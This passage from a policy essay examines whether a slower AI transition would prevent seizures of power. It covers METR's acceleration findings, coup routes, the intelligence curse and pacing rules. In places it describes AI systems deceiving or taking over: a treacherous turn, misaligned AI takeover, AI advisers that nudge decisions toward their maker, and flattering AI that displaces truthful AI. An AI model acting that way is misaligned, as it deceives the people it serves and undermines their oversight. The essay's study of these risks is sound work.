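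It is also uncertain how close any company is to the bottom row. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a lead of nearly six months did earlier.

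METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner than before. He has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, and a doubling time of half a month remains speculative. He reads the evidence as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power. This rules out the strongest claims about such shortages, though shortages could still start to matter later. Some better algorithms might also work only in larger training runs, in which case cleverer AI researchers could not make up for a lack of chips.

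### From a capability gap to power

Even a ratio of 64 wouldn't by itself give the leader control of anything. Capability in the formula means what a model can do when tested. Power depends on what the model's owner can get done against opposition, which can be far less. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Models may soon pass that test, but running a ministry against the wishes of its staff would be much harder.

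The leader's opponents also start with more of almost everything else. A state has police, money and the legal authority to enter a data centre or cut off its electricity. A rival's weaker AI may be able to defend against the leader's stronger one, particularly if the rival has more chips to run it on. Even a 64-fold advantage at writing software might not help the leader seize power, but a 19% advantage could be decisive if it let the leader do something nobody else could counter.

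In his review, Kokotajlo estimates how large a technological lead would allow one power to dominate the rest. He thinks a 30-year lead would probably have been enough during the Industrial Revolution. He considers a transition 10 to 100 times as fast, which would reduce the lead needed to between 3 years and 0.3 years (a little under four months). A three-month lead falls just short of this range. Kokotajlo says he has not investigated the point in detail. He adds that a leader able to dominate the rest might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

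Paul Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but thought this implausible for a smaller entity such as a company. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government without having to fight it, through lobbying and activism made more effective by technology.

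That reply makes the duration of a lead as important as its size. A leader needs time to turn its advantage into power, because lobbyists work to a legislature's timetable and factories take time to build. Suppose that rapid progress lasts six months and then levels off, and the rival stays three months behind throughout. The rival reaches the leader's final level three months after the leader does, so the leader has at most nine months to use its advantage. In a ten-year transition the leader would have ten years, though with a much smaller gap for most of that time. A fast transition gives the leader a larger advantage but less time to turn it into soldiers, laws or allies. Speed helps a seizure of power most if AI can do that work quickly too, or if the leader uses its advantage to stop the rival from ever catching up.

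### The time that courts, legislatures and rivals need

The leader's opponents also need time to notice what is happening and then agree on a response. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. If only technology accelerated, it would be like a century of normal technological progress in which people were awake for just an hour and forty minutes a day.

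The law requires some delays. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one possible cause was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If AI capability doubled every half month, it would double during that notice period.

AI could help judges and legislators read evidence and draft laws faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thought and institutional schedules to still limit how fast they can act. Opponents of a power grab would also need access to good AI, and a leader with exclusive access would have a reason to deny it to them.

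METR's work at Anthropic shows how long it can take just to find out what a company's AI is doing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

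The information that did come out was months old. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days later. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, it would have roughly doubled by then. If it doubled every half month, it would have grown more than 150-fold, and METR's judgement would have been out of date by the time it was published. There was a similar delay with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) did not publish its view that the report failed to adequately support its conclusion until May.

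Outsiders also read a simpler account than METR did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

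Outsiders without access to the company might have missed the acceleration altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The argument fails when the data include models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. If a company stopped releasing its best models, outsiders would have even less evidence of its progress.

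Good data don't guarantee that experts will notice in time either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction that by the end of the year the best models would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March one model had an estimated limit of about 12 hours, up from five, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could hardly have settled an argument about whether to intervene.

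Legislatures have so far seen no more of the report than the public has. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the complete report. A week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate competitors. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the committee could receive the report in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the American Congress to subpoena the report.

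None of this suggests that Anthropic was concealing a plot. It let METR in voluntarily and says it broadly agrees with the findings. But a company whose leaders wanted to seize power would presumably be less open, and an evaluator measuring the speed of research might not discover a secret loyalty. The episode supports the version of premise 3 in which a leader advances unobserved. It gives less support to the claim that slowing down would solve the problem. A slower transition would make a four-month-old finding less out of date, but it wouldn't restore the redacted pages or give Byrne's committee a right to read them.

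### Slow routes to a seizure of power

More time helps a country's defenders only if they use it better than the would-be ruler does. Executive coups are a reason to doubt that they will. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups, but recently less so against elected leaders who remove checks gradually. He considers the clearest case to be Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He also mentions Hungary, where checks and balances disappeared step by step.

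These changes happened in public, over years. Venezuela's opposition understood the danger well enough to briefly remove and detain the president, but he returned to power. Lack of warning was not the main problem, so extra years would not necessarily have helped.

Advanced AI could make such a leader more likely to succeed. He could use it to plan each move while denying comparable systems to his opponents. He could also use it to replace officials who might object, one department at a time, leaving fewer people able to refuse his next order. This would be easier in a ten-year transition than in a six-month one, because automating ministries and an army takes time. But the longer period would also include two or three elections in which voters could remove him. Whether the extra time helped him or the voters would depend on how much he had automated, and how far he controlled the courts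 and the press, by each election.

In his original argument, Kokotajlo describes another slow route, in which a company or country gets so far ahead during a gradual takeoff that it could dominate everyone else. He reasoned that nobody had managed this in the Industrial Revolution because spies and competitors had decades to copy from a whole economy, but a single company might only have to guard its ideas for a few years. It could also use its wealth to lobby for regulations that kept new competitors out, and more users would bring it more data.

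His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the argument in its general form. He told a commenter that the correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion wherever progress was widely distributed. But he thought that if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. If that is right, the danger comes from concentrated research, and a slow transition would be safer only to the extent that it spread the research out.

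A country might also become dominant by growing faster than all the others. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this changes if growth rates keep rising. In their example, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a period ahead. The leader is 2.7 times as large as the follower at first, about 20 times as large after one period, and about 150 times as large after two.

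Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines what could prevent this. One obstacle is trade among the other countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. The leading country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

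Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from their AI by letting, say, German manufacturers use it to build robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales, which would leave the country poorer in the short term but with a larger share of the world economy later.

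Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had already taken over the United States might also make the effort, so a coup in one country could lead to control over the others.

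This route is only partly compatible with a slow transition. It could take years, but output would eventually have to double every couple of years, compared with about every thirty years in recent history. It is also harder to resist than a coup, because the leading country could become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, so its rivals would have no illegal act to oppose.

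## When power ends up with a few without anyone seizing it

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could hold most of the world's power without having taken it by force. Something similar could happen inside a country. If AI does most of the work and a few thousand people own the AI, those people may come to make the decisions that matter, although none of them planned it. This possibility complicates the argument that gradual disempowerment and the seizure of power are separate dangers. If gradual disempowerment usually ends with a few people in charge, then choosing a pace is partly choosing between two ways that power could become concentrated.

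### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People suffer domination when someone has illegitimate power to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has similar power over players but doesn't dominate them, because the coach uses it with their consent and for their benefit. People suffer incapacitation when they can no longer build a good life, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Humanity as a whole suffers disenfranchisement when it no longer has any influence over how civilisation develops.

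Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, but human rulers can also dominate and incapacitate people, and they can do one without the other. Whenever one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person loses by it, but everyone can simultaneously gain the power to do things. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while the patients get well. So a government that nobody could remove might make its subjects richer and healthier than anyone alive today while still dominating them. On a view that Bales traces to the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if the government never gives an unwelcome order.

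Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, would not happen under a human dictator, because civilisation would still follow the whims of a human. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* instead focuses on severe and lasting disempowerment of most people, which a dictator could certainly cause. Kulveit and colleagues warn that humanity itself could lose influence, but several of the mechanisms they describe show most directly that most people would. Their critics doubt that the remaining few would also lose influence.

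### Four outcomes

It helps to ask whether anyone intended the outcome and whether any human still holds power at the end. Here, an AI system intends an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about.

| | Some people keep power | No human keeps power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended it | A small group carries out a coup | Misaligned AI takes over |
| Nobody intended it | Owners of capital keep control while everyone else loses bargaining power | Competition carries along even heads of state and company leaders |

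*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers AI powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. If such AI were aligned, a group that controlled it could take over however it liked, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. Solving alignment would therefore prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but a coup by the people who control the AI would be just as possible.

In her profile of extreme power concentration, Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control, but they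 don't need to, because their AI nudges every major decision in their favour. Hadshar notes elsewhere in the profile that AI advisers might favour their maker because someone trained them to, or because nobody thought carefully about their training. The Apex story would look much the same from outside whether or not anyone had planned it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that the slower things change, the less difference there is between selfishly grabbing power and growing to avoid falling behind. He asks whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. He also imagines a government that runs its own slightly superhuman AI, with a muddled set of instructions that rival factions keep editing. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginal, even though each edit could have been an ordinary political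 victory.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare, and no competitors, could still find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition among many systems could lead to the same end state, and *The Veto Variable* concludes that this end state should be the concern, whatever the route. The route still matters a good deal for prevention, though, because a law against coups does nothing about an economy that can run without people.

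### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give the fullest account of how owners and officials might end up with power they never seized. They argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. One is that people bring in taxes and profits. Technology companies, for example, provide free meals and laundry because they need programmers. The other is that people can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. Once AI brings in the money, the first reason is gone, as in the earlier example of a state that lives on AI profits.

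The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil or minerals has little to gain from its people's skills. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If states came to depend on AI profits as those two countries depend on oil, that would be a sign that the intelligence curse was beginning.

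But oil states don't all treat their people alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, explain the difference by arguing that rulers built welfare states out of fear when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Norway escaped the resource curse for a different reason, which is that it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

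Drago and Laine doubt that fear of an uprising would restrain a government with advanced AI, which could spot threats early and use drones against rebels. Such a government would also have less reason than an oil state to diversify its economy, because AI doesn't run out as oil does. Norway is the more hopeful precedent. Its government had the same temptation as those of other oil states, but its institutions, which predated the oil money, withstood it. A slow transition would help a country that used the early years to build such institutions, but if AI profits replaced wages early on, it would prolong government by people with little reason to care about the public.

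These concerns are mainly about power rather than money. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, counts factories and data centres as capital, and its main concern is that people who already hold power would become more effective and harder to dislodge. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also describes AI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions, but he treats this as a tail risk and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

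In the intelligence curse, somebody still collects the profits, and Drago and Laine expect the powerful to remain human, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires a further step, in which these people lose their power too.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

Davidson doubts that further step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that governments could lose their reason to serve citizens and that this could concentrate power among owners, executives and officials. But after considering the economy, culture and the state, he finds little reason to think everyone would lose power if AI is aligned.

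His economic argument relies on his point that people can lose their wages without losing their income, and he adds that AI could invest their capital for them. He doesn't expect AI systems to become rich themselves, even if they earn wages. Anyone with enough chips can make more copies of an AI worker, so competition would push its pay down towards the cost of running it. The AI would have nothing left to spend, so human demand would continue to determine what gets produced.

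One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. He added that people who lose their savings today can still earn a living, whereas a single theft could ruin someone with only capital income. These are good reasons to expect many people to end up poor or insecure, but weaker evidence that AI would end up richer than its owners because, as another participant objected, the same rules keep AI systems from investing. The result would be a smaller group of rich people. A better objection is that companies compete too, and some still earn more than their costs and grow. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to the minimum, though he thought they might come close.

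Davidson argued that AI may make most of what people watch, but people with money will choose what to watch. He expected anyone harmed by AI content to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to imitate those who flourish. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what consumers want. As an example, he cited anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, which he thinks influence Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI that produced the culture, and suggested that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced Musk's power and influence.

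A commenter offered a better historical test. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI would end that shortage of witty writing. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AI used to make content, their content might still be nearly as entertaining as everyone else's, and people could choose it because they preferred its message. This supports Davidson's view if extra spending soon stops making content more engaging.

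The two sides disagree most about the state. Davidson estimates that perhaps dozens of people would lead the dominant countries and AI companies, and he can't see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. They would have truthful AI to warn them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take control of whatever the delegates had won.

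Kulveit thinks this misunderstands who controls a large institution. He asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state in general, officials end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. This is a problem for anyone worried about both risks, because making AI loyal to institutions is an obvious defence against coups. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AI's goals, and why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

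Another co-author thought that leaders might knowingly accept this outcome. A leader could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused such bargains would fall behind those who took them. To agree to stop, leaders would also have to divide the gains from cooperation, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

Davidson thinks convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. If those two were equally likely and never overlapped, disempowerment despite solved alignment would account for about one in 21 catastrophes of these three kinds. The estimate deserves little weight, because Davidson had spent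 a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as aligned. Kulveit says his argument holds if aligned AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without being egregiously bad. He agrees that it fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection. Davidson said he would worry much less even under Kulveit's weaker definition. One co-author's main concern was instead that safe AI might perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors wouldn't use it, in which case the world could still run on misaligned systems after researchers had solved alignment.

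### The case for everyone losing

Davidson also tried to argue the other side. Besides his scenario of AI that diverts most resources to its own ends, he wrote one in which researchers have solved alignment. Companies could make truthful AI, but it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery, so they stop selling it. Not wanting to admit this, they stop using it internally, and even their owners lose good advice. Governments choose AI that praises their motives. A minority keeps truthful AI and holds on to its wealth, which is less than 1% of the total, but loses every vote about how to use the rest.

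He thought the scenario was coherent but had doubts about it, mainly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't. Companies would also have strong reasons to use truthful models themselves.

Good advice may not help much, because people have to want it. The researcher Steve Byrnes calls this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have told him not to impose them. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that a leader like Chávez would listen to an AI either. This is a fair point against Davidson's confidence in truthful advisers. But a leader who makes bad economic policy can still be very good at keeping power, which is the ability Davidson's argument requires.

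Raymond Douglas, another co-author, answered a critic who thought humans would stay in control if AI didn't lie egregiously, AI didn't have strong legal rights, and there was no all-out global war. Douglas largely accepted the conditions about lying and war but didn't think they were enough. He said much of the harm companies do today comes from ruthless optimisation and from statements that mislead without being false. He expected the condition about rights to fail first. AI might have no legal rights and still make more and more decisions because of competition, with people struggling to oversee them.

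He also doubted that owners and politicians would step in. He has little idea what the companies in his own share portfolio are doing, and he suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in the companies they run. An executive who notices that the company is causing harm can close a department, but that doesn't end the harm if every competitor is doing the same thing to survive. Politicians already leave some citizens in terrible conditions because they have stronger incentives to do other things.

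The critic still couldn't see when humans would lose power altogether. The critic argued that shareholders usually get the profits of companies they don't understand, and that if people were starving while the economy built gold statues of AI gods, a politician could surely win by promising to stop it. The critic asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and no human ended up in charge. Douglas had described pressures on shareholders, executives and politicians, which make it believable that most people would lose influence but don't explain, step by step, how every human would.

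The process may also stop short, because concentrating power leaves fewer competitors, and a few leaders can agree more easily than thousands. Davidson therefore avoided rule by a small elite in his scenarios, as he found it hard to see how the elite would then lose power. Rivalry between countries might still keep up the competitive pressure, particularly if they couldn't verify one another's AI. Douglas also values the idea of gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks the process makes an AI takeover more likely, as a race between developers does. This treats it as a contributor to another catastrophe, which is close to Davidson's view.

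### How the two routes differ

If Davidson is roughly right, slow drift and coups often both leave power with a few people, but the resulting regimes may not be equally bad. He thinks coups lead to more extreme concentration. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar similarly says that one person is unlikely to end up ruling without a power grab. Economic forces could more easily leave hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

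The number of people who hold power matters because a larger group is likely to hold a wider range of values, and some of its members may question what the rest are doing. How they gained power matters too. Hadshar thinks that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. People who became powerful because their shares rose in value were not selected for that willingness, though power could corrupt them later.

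Life under such owners might be pleasant. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar includes a scenario in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the best material benefits. The voters are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In Bales's terms, these voters are not incapacitated, but the oligarchs dominate them.

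*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts concentration of power as permanent disempowerment only if the means of correcting it also fail. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might fail under a regime that runs on AI. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force. Human dictators die, but a government of AI systems could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

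These reasons apply most clearly after a successful coup. Slow drift could leave courts, elections and rival owners in place, so there would be more ways to reverse it. But people would have to use them, and the contented voters in the interview don't want to. After a coup, people would at least know that something had gone wrong. Under slow drift they could lose the ability to understand what is happening, and Hadshar suspects that this loss may become irreversible early on.

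So a slow transition may lead to a milder and more reversible kind of rule by a few, but that could still end in a power grab after years of gradual concentration. Hadshar expects the routes to reinforce one another. Concentrated wealth buys political influence and helps its owners seize power. A group that already owned most of the AI and employed few people would have hardly anyone left to persuade. In that case, slowing the transition would postpone a seizure of power and perhaps make it easier, depending on how many independent companies and governments remained.

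## Why a slow transition need not have many actors

Premise 1 is that a slow transition keeps several actors near the frontier, because rivals have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect this to preserve something like the existing balance of power. They also see an advantage in having many separate AI systems, because it would matter less if any one of them had a flaw or made a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

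The argument about catching up works best if the transition is slow because AI is hard to improve. Every developer then faces the same difficulty, and those behind can learn from the leader's successes. But a transition might also be slow because somebody slowed it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss doing this through the choice of design. An AI modelled on the brain would be harder for people to understand and control, but its opacity might also make it worse at improving itself, and they suggest that this could be a reason to prefer it. No official would have to enforce this. But most proposals that companies and researchers made in 2026 need somebody to hold developers back, and whoever does so can also affect which developers keep up.

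### Four combinations of pace and number of actors

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes a concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else, from a fast takeoff and from an intelligence explosion. Discussions of takeoff often conflate these ideas. Carlsmith notes that a takeoff could be fast even if nobody got far ahead and AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

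For premise 1, the important difference is between an explosion, which is one reason capability might grow quickly, and concentration, which is about who has that capability. If four companies each had AI that could do its own research, four explosions could happen at the same time. A company could also get far ahead without an explosion by buying most of the world's advanced chips.

Pace and the number of actors can combine in four ways. People worry most about coups when the transition is fast and has one actor. For example, a company might automate its research, keep the resulting models to itself and get far ahead of everyone else within months.

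A fast transition could also have many actors. Carlsmith mentions Nick Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang, in which the world has more computing power than its software can exploit. Suppose a university then publishes an algorithm that makes existing chips a hundred times as useful for AI. Every company with a large data centre could build much better models within weeks, and they might stay roughly level with one another.

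Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a slow transition with many actors. A developer licenses its system to banks and hospitals, competitors release alternatives a year later, and over twenty years no company keeps the lead for long.

The remaining combination is a slow transition with one actor. A government might license a single company to build frontier AI and allow it one new model every two years. The transition could last decades without a second company coming near the frontier. Telephone service in the United States developed roughly this way, with AT&T, a regulated company, dominating it for most of the twentieth century.

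This last combination is the counterexample to premise 1, so the premise can be true only as a claim about what usually happens. How often it holds depends on why the transition is slow.

Even where premise 1 holds, having many actors protects people from a single ruler but doesn't guarantee them any influence. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. He describes a future in which many misaligned AI systems compete with one another and people have as little say as chimpanzees do now.

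### How close the leading developers are

At the end of 2026, the leading developers were very close in capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, which an OpenAI model held. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represented roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

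This happened even though METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If every such speed-up put the leader too far ahead to catch, Anthropic's released models should have pulled away from OpenAI's, but they didn't.

The tie is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. Amodei writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry. If OpenAI gained as much from this as Anthropic did, we would expect a tie, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only one company benefited. A doubling is also far from an explosion. Finally, the comparison covers only released models, and either company might have a better one internally.

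The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that ideas, skilled staff and chips were spread widely enough among the leading American companies for two of them to keep pace with each other through a moderate acceleration in AI progress. That could change if a company's own AI made most of its discoveries and the company kept them secret.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind, and the best of these models were Chinese. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) similarly estimates that the US leads China in AI research by a few months.

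Some companies stay close behind the leader by distilling its model, which means training their own model on its answers, or by stealing its algorithms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, therefore expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This weakens the case for premise 1, because a company that depends on copying can't use the leader's slowdown to catch up. It would stay about as many months behind as copying takes, although the gap in capability would be smaller because progress would be slower.

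### One pace, two rules

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that everyone talks about pacing but nobody knows what it would involve. He proposes using three methods in sequence. Input limits restrict the resources used to improve AI, such as computing power. Safety gates make developers meet a standard before they go further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time.

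The effect of a speed limit can depend heavily on how the rule is worded. Suppose a leader is ten points ahead of its only rival on the Epoch index, and both improve by 14 points a year. The rival is then 10/14 of a year behind, or a little under nine months. The government decides to halve the pace of the frontier, to seven points a year.

It could limit each company to seven points of improvement a year. The gap would stay at ten points, but the rival's lag would grow to 10/7 of a year, or 17 months, and stay there while the rule lasted.

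The government could instead set a ceiling that starts at the leader's level and rises by seven points a year, and let companies below it improve as fast as they can. The rival would still gain 14 points a year while the leader gained seven, so the rival would catch up after 17 months.

The frontier moves equally slowly under both rules, but one makes the leader's advantage last and the other removes it. Premise 1 is doubtful in the first case and true in the second.

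Real proposals raise the same issue. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, but only if it is a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The effect depends on what the model is compared with. A follower's new model might be much better than its old one but no better than the leader's. The follower could use it at once and catch up if the law compared it with the best model anyone had built, but would have to wait if the law compared it with the follower's own previous model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself. That wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a law modelled on it would favour followers.

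Input limits can also either shrink the largest companies' lead or preserve it, depending on how they are designed. Capping every company at the same amount of computing power for research would hold back the largest companies most, while making every company halve its current use would leave the largest still the largest. Lifland prefers caps on computing power for AI research to rules that block a model until its safety measures match its capabilities. Leicht thinks such caps are attractive because they are easy to measure and agree to, but fears that companies could game them fairly easily.

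A safety gate has a fixed cost, which matters more to a small company. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a $50 million set of tests, but that cost might keep a new company out of the market. Applying the tests only to models near the frontier would spare small companies at first, but they would face the full cost just as they were about to become serious rivals.

### Who decides and who is shut out

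The choice of rule depends on who gets to write it. The table compares five ways of slowing the transition.

| Means of slowing | Who decides | Who falls behind or gets shut out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's restraint | Its executives | The company itself | The company |
| Agreement among leading companies | A few chief executives | Possibly smaller companies | The members, or a government that backs them |
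| National law | A legislature and a regulator | Companies that can't afford to comply | Regulators and courts |
| Single national project | The government and the project's managers | Every other developer in the country | The state |
| International deal | The governments that sign | Countries and companies that are not yet at the frontier | Governments checking one another |

Restraint by one company is the method that best fits premise 1, because it excludes nobody and gives rivals time to catch up. But the closer the rivals are, the less one company's restraint slows the transition. If Anthropic had stopped work in November, when OpenAI was level with it, OpenAI's next model would have become the frontier.

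Anthropic's measures so far would have had little effect even if it had no rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would slow progress by two to three days. It thinks this figure is slightly too low, but still expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If developers kept up that wait throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

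Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same group's takeoff model to the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they can't use yet. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström, who wants AI developers to stop altogether, had compared Amodei's original plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He changed the slower speed to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait.

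Small delays also give rivals little chance to catch up. Anthropic hopes that good practices will spread through the industry by example. Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy, because a leading company has more influence of this kind, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. Still, a company that thinks its influence depends on leading has a reason to hold back only as far as it can without losing the lead.

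In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which also says that intense competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

### Agreements among companies

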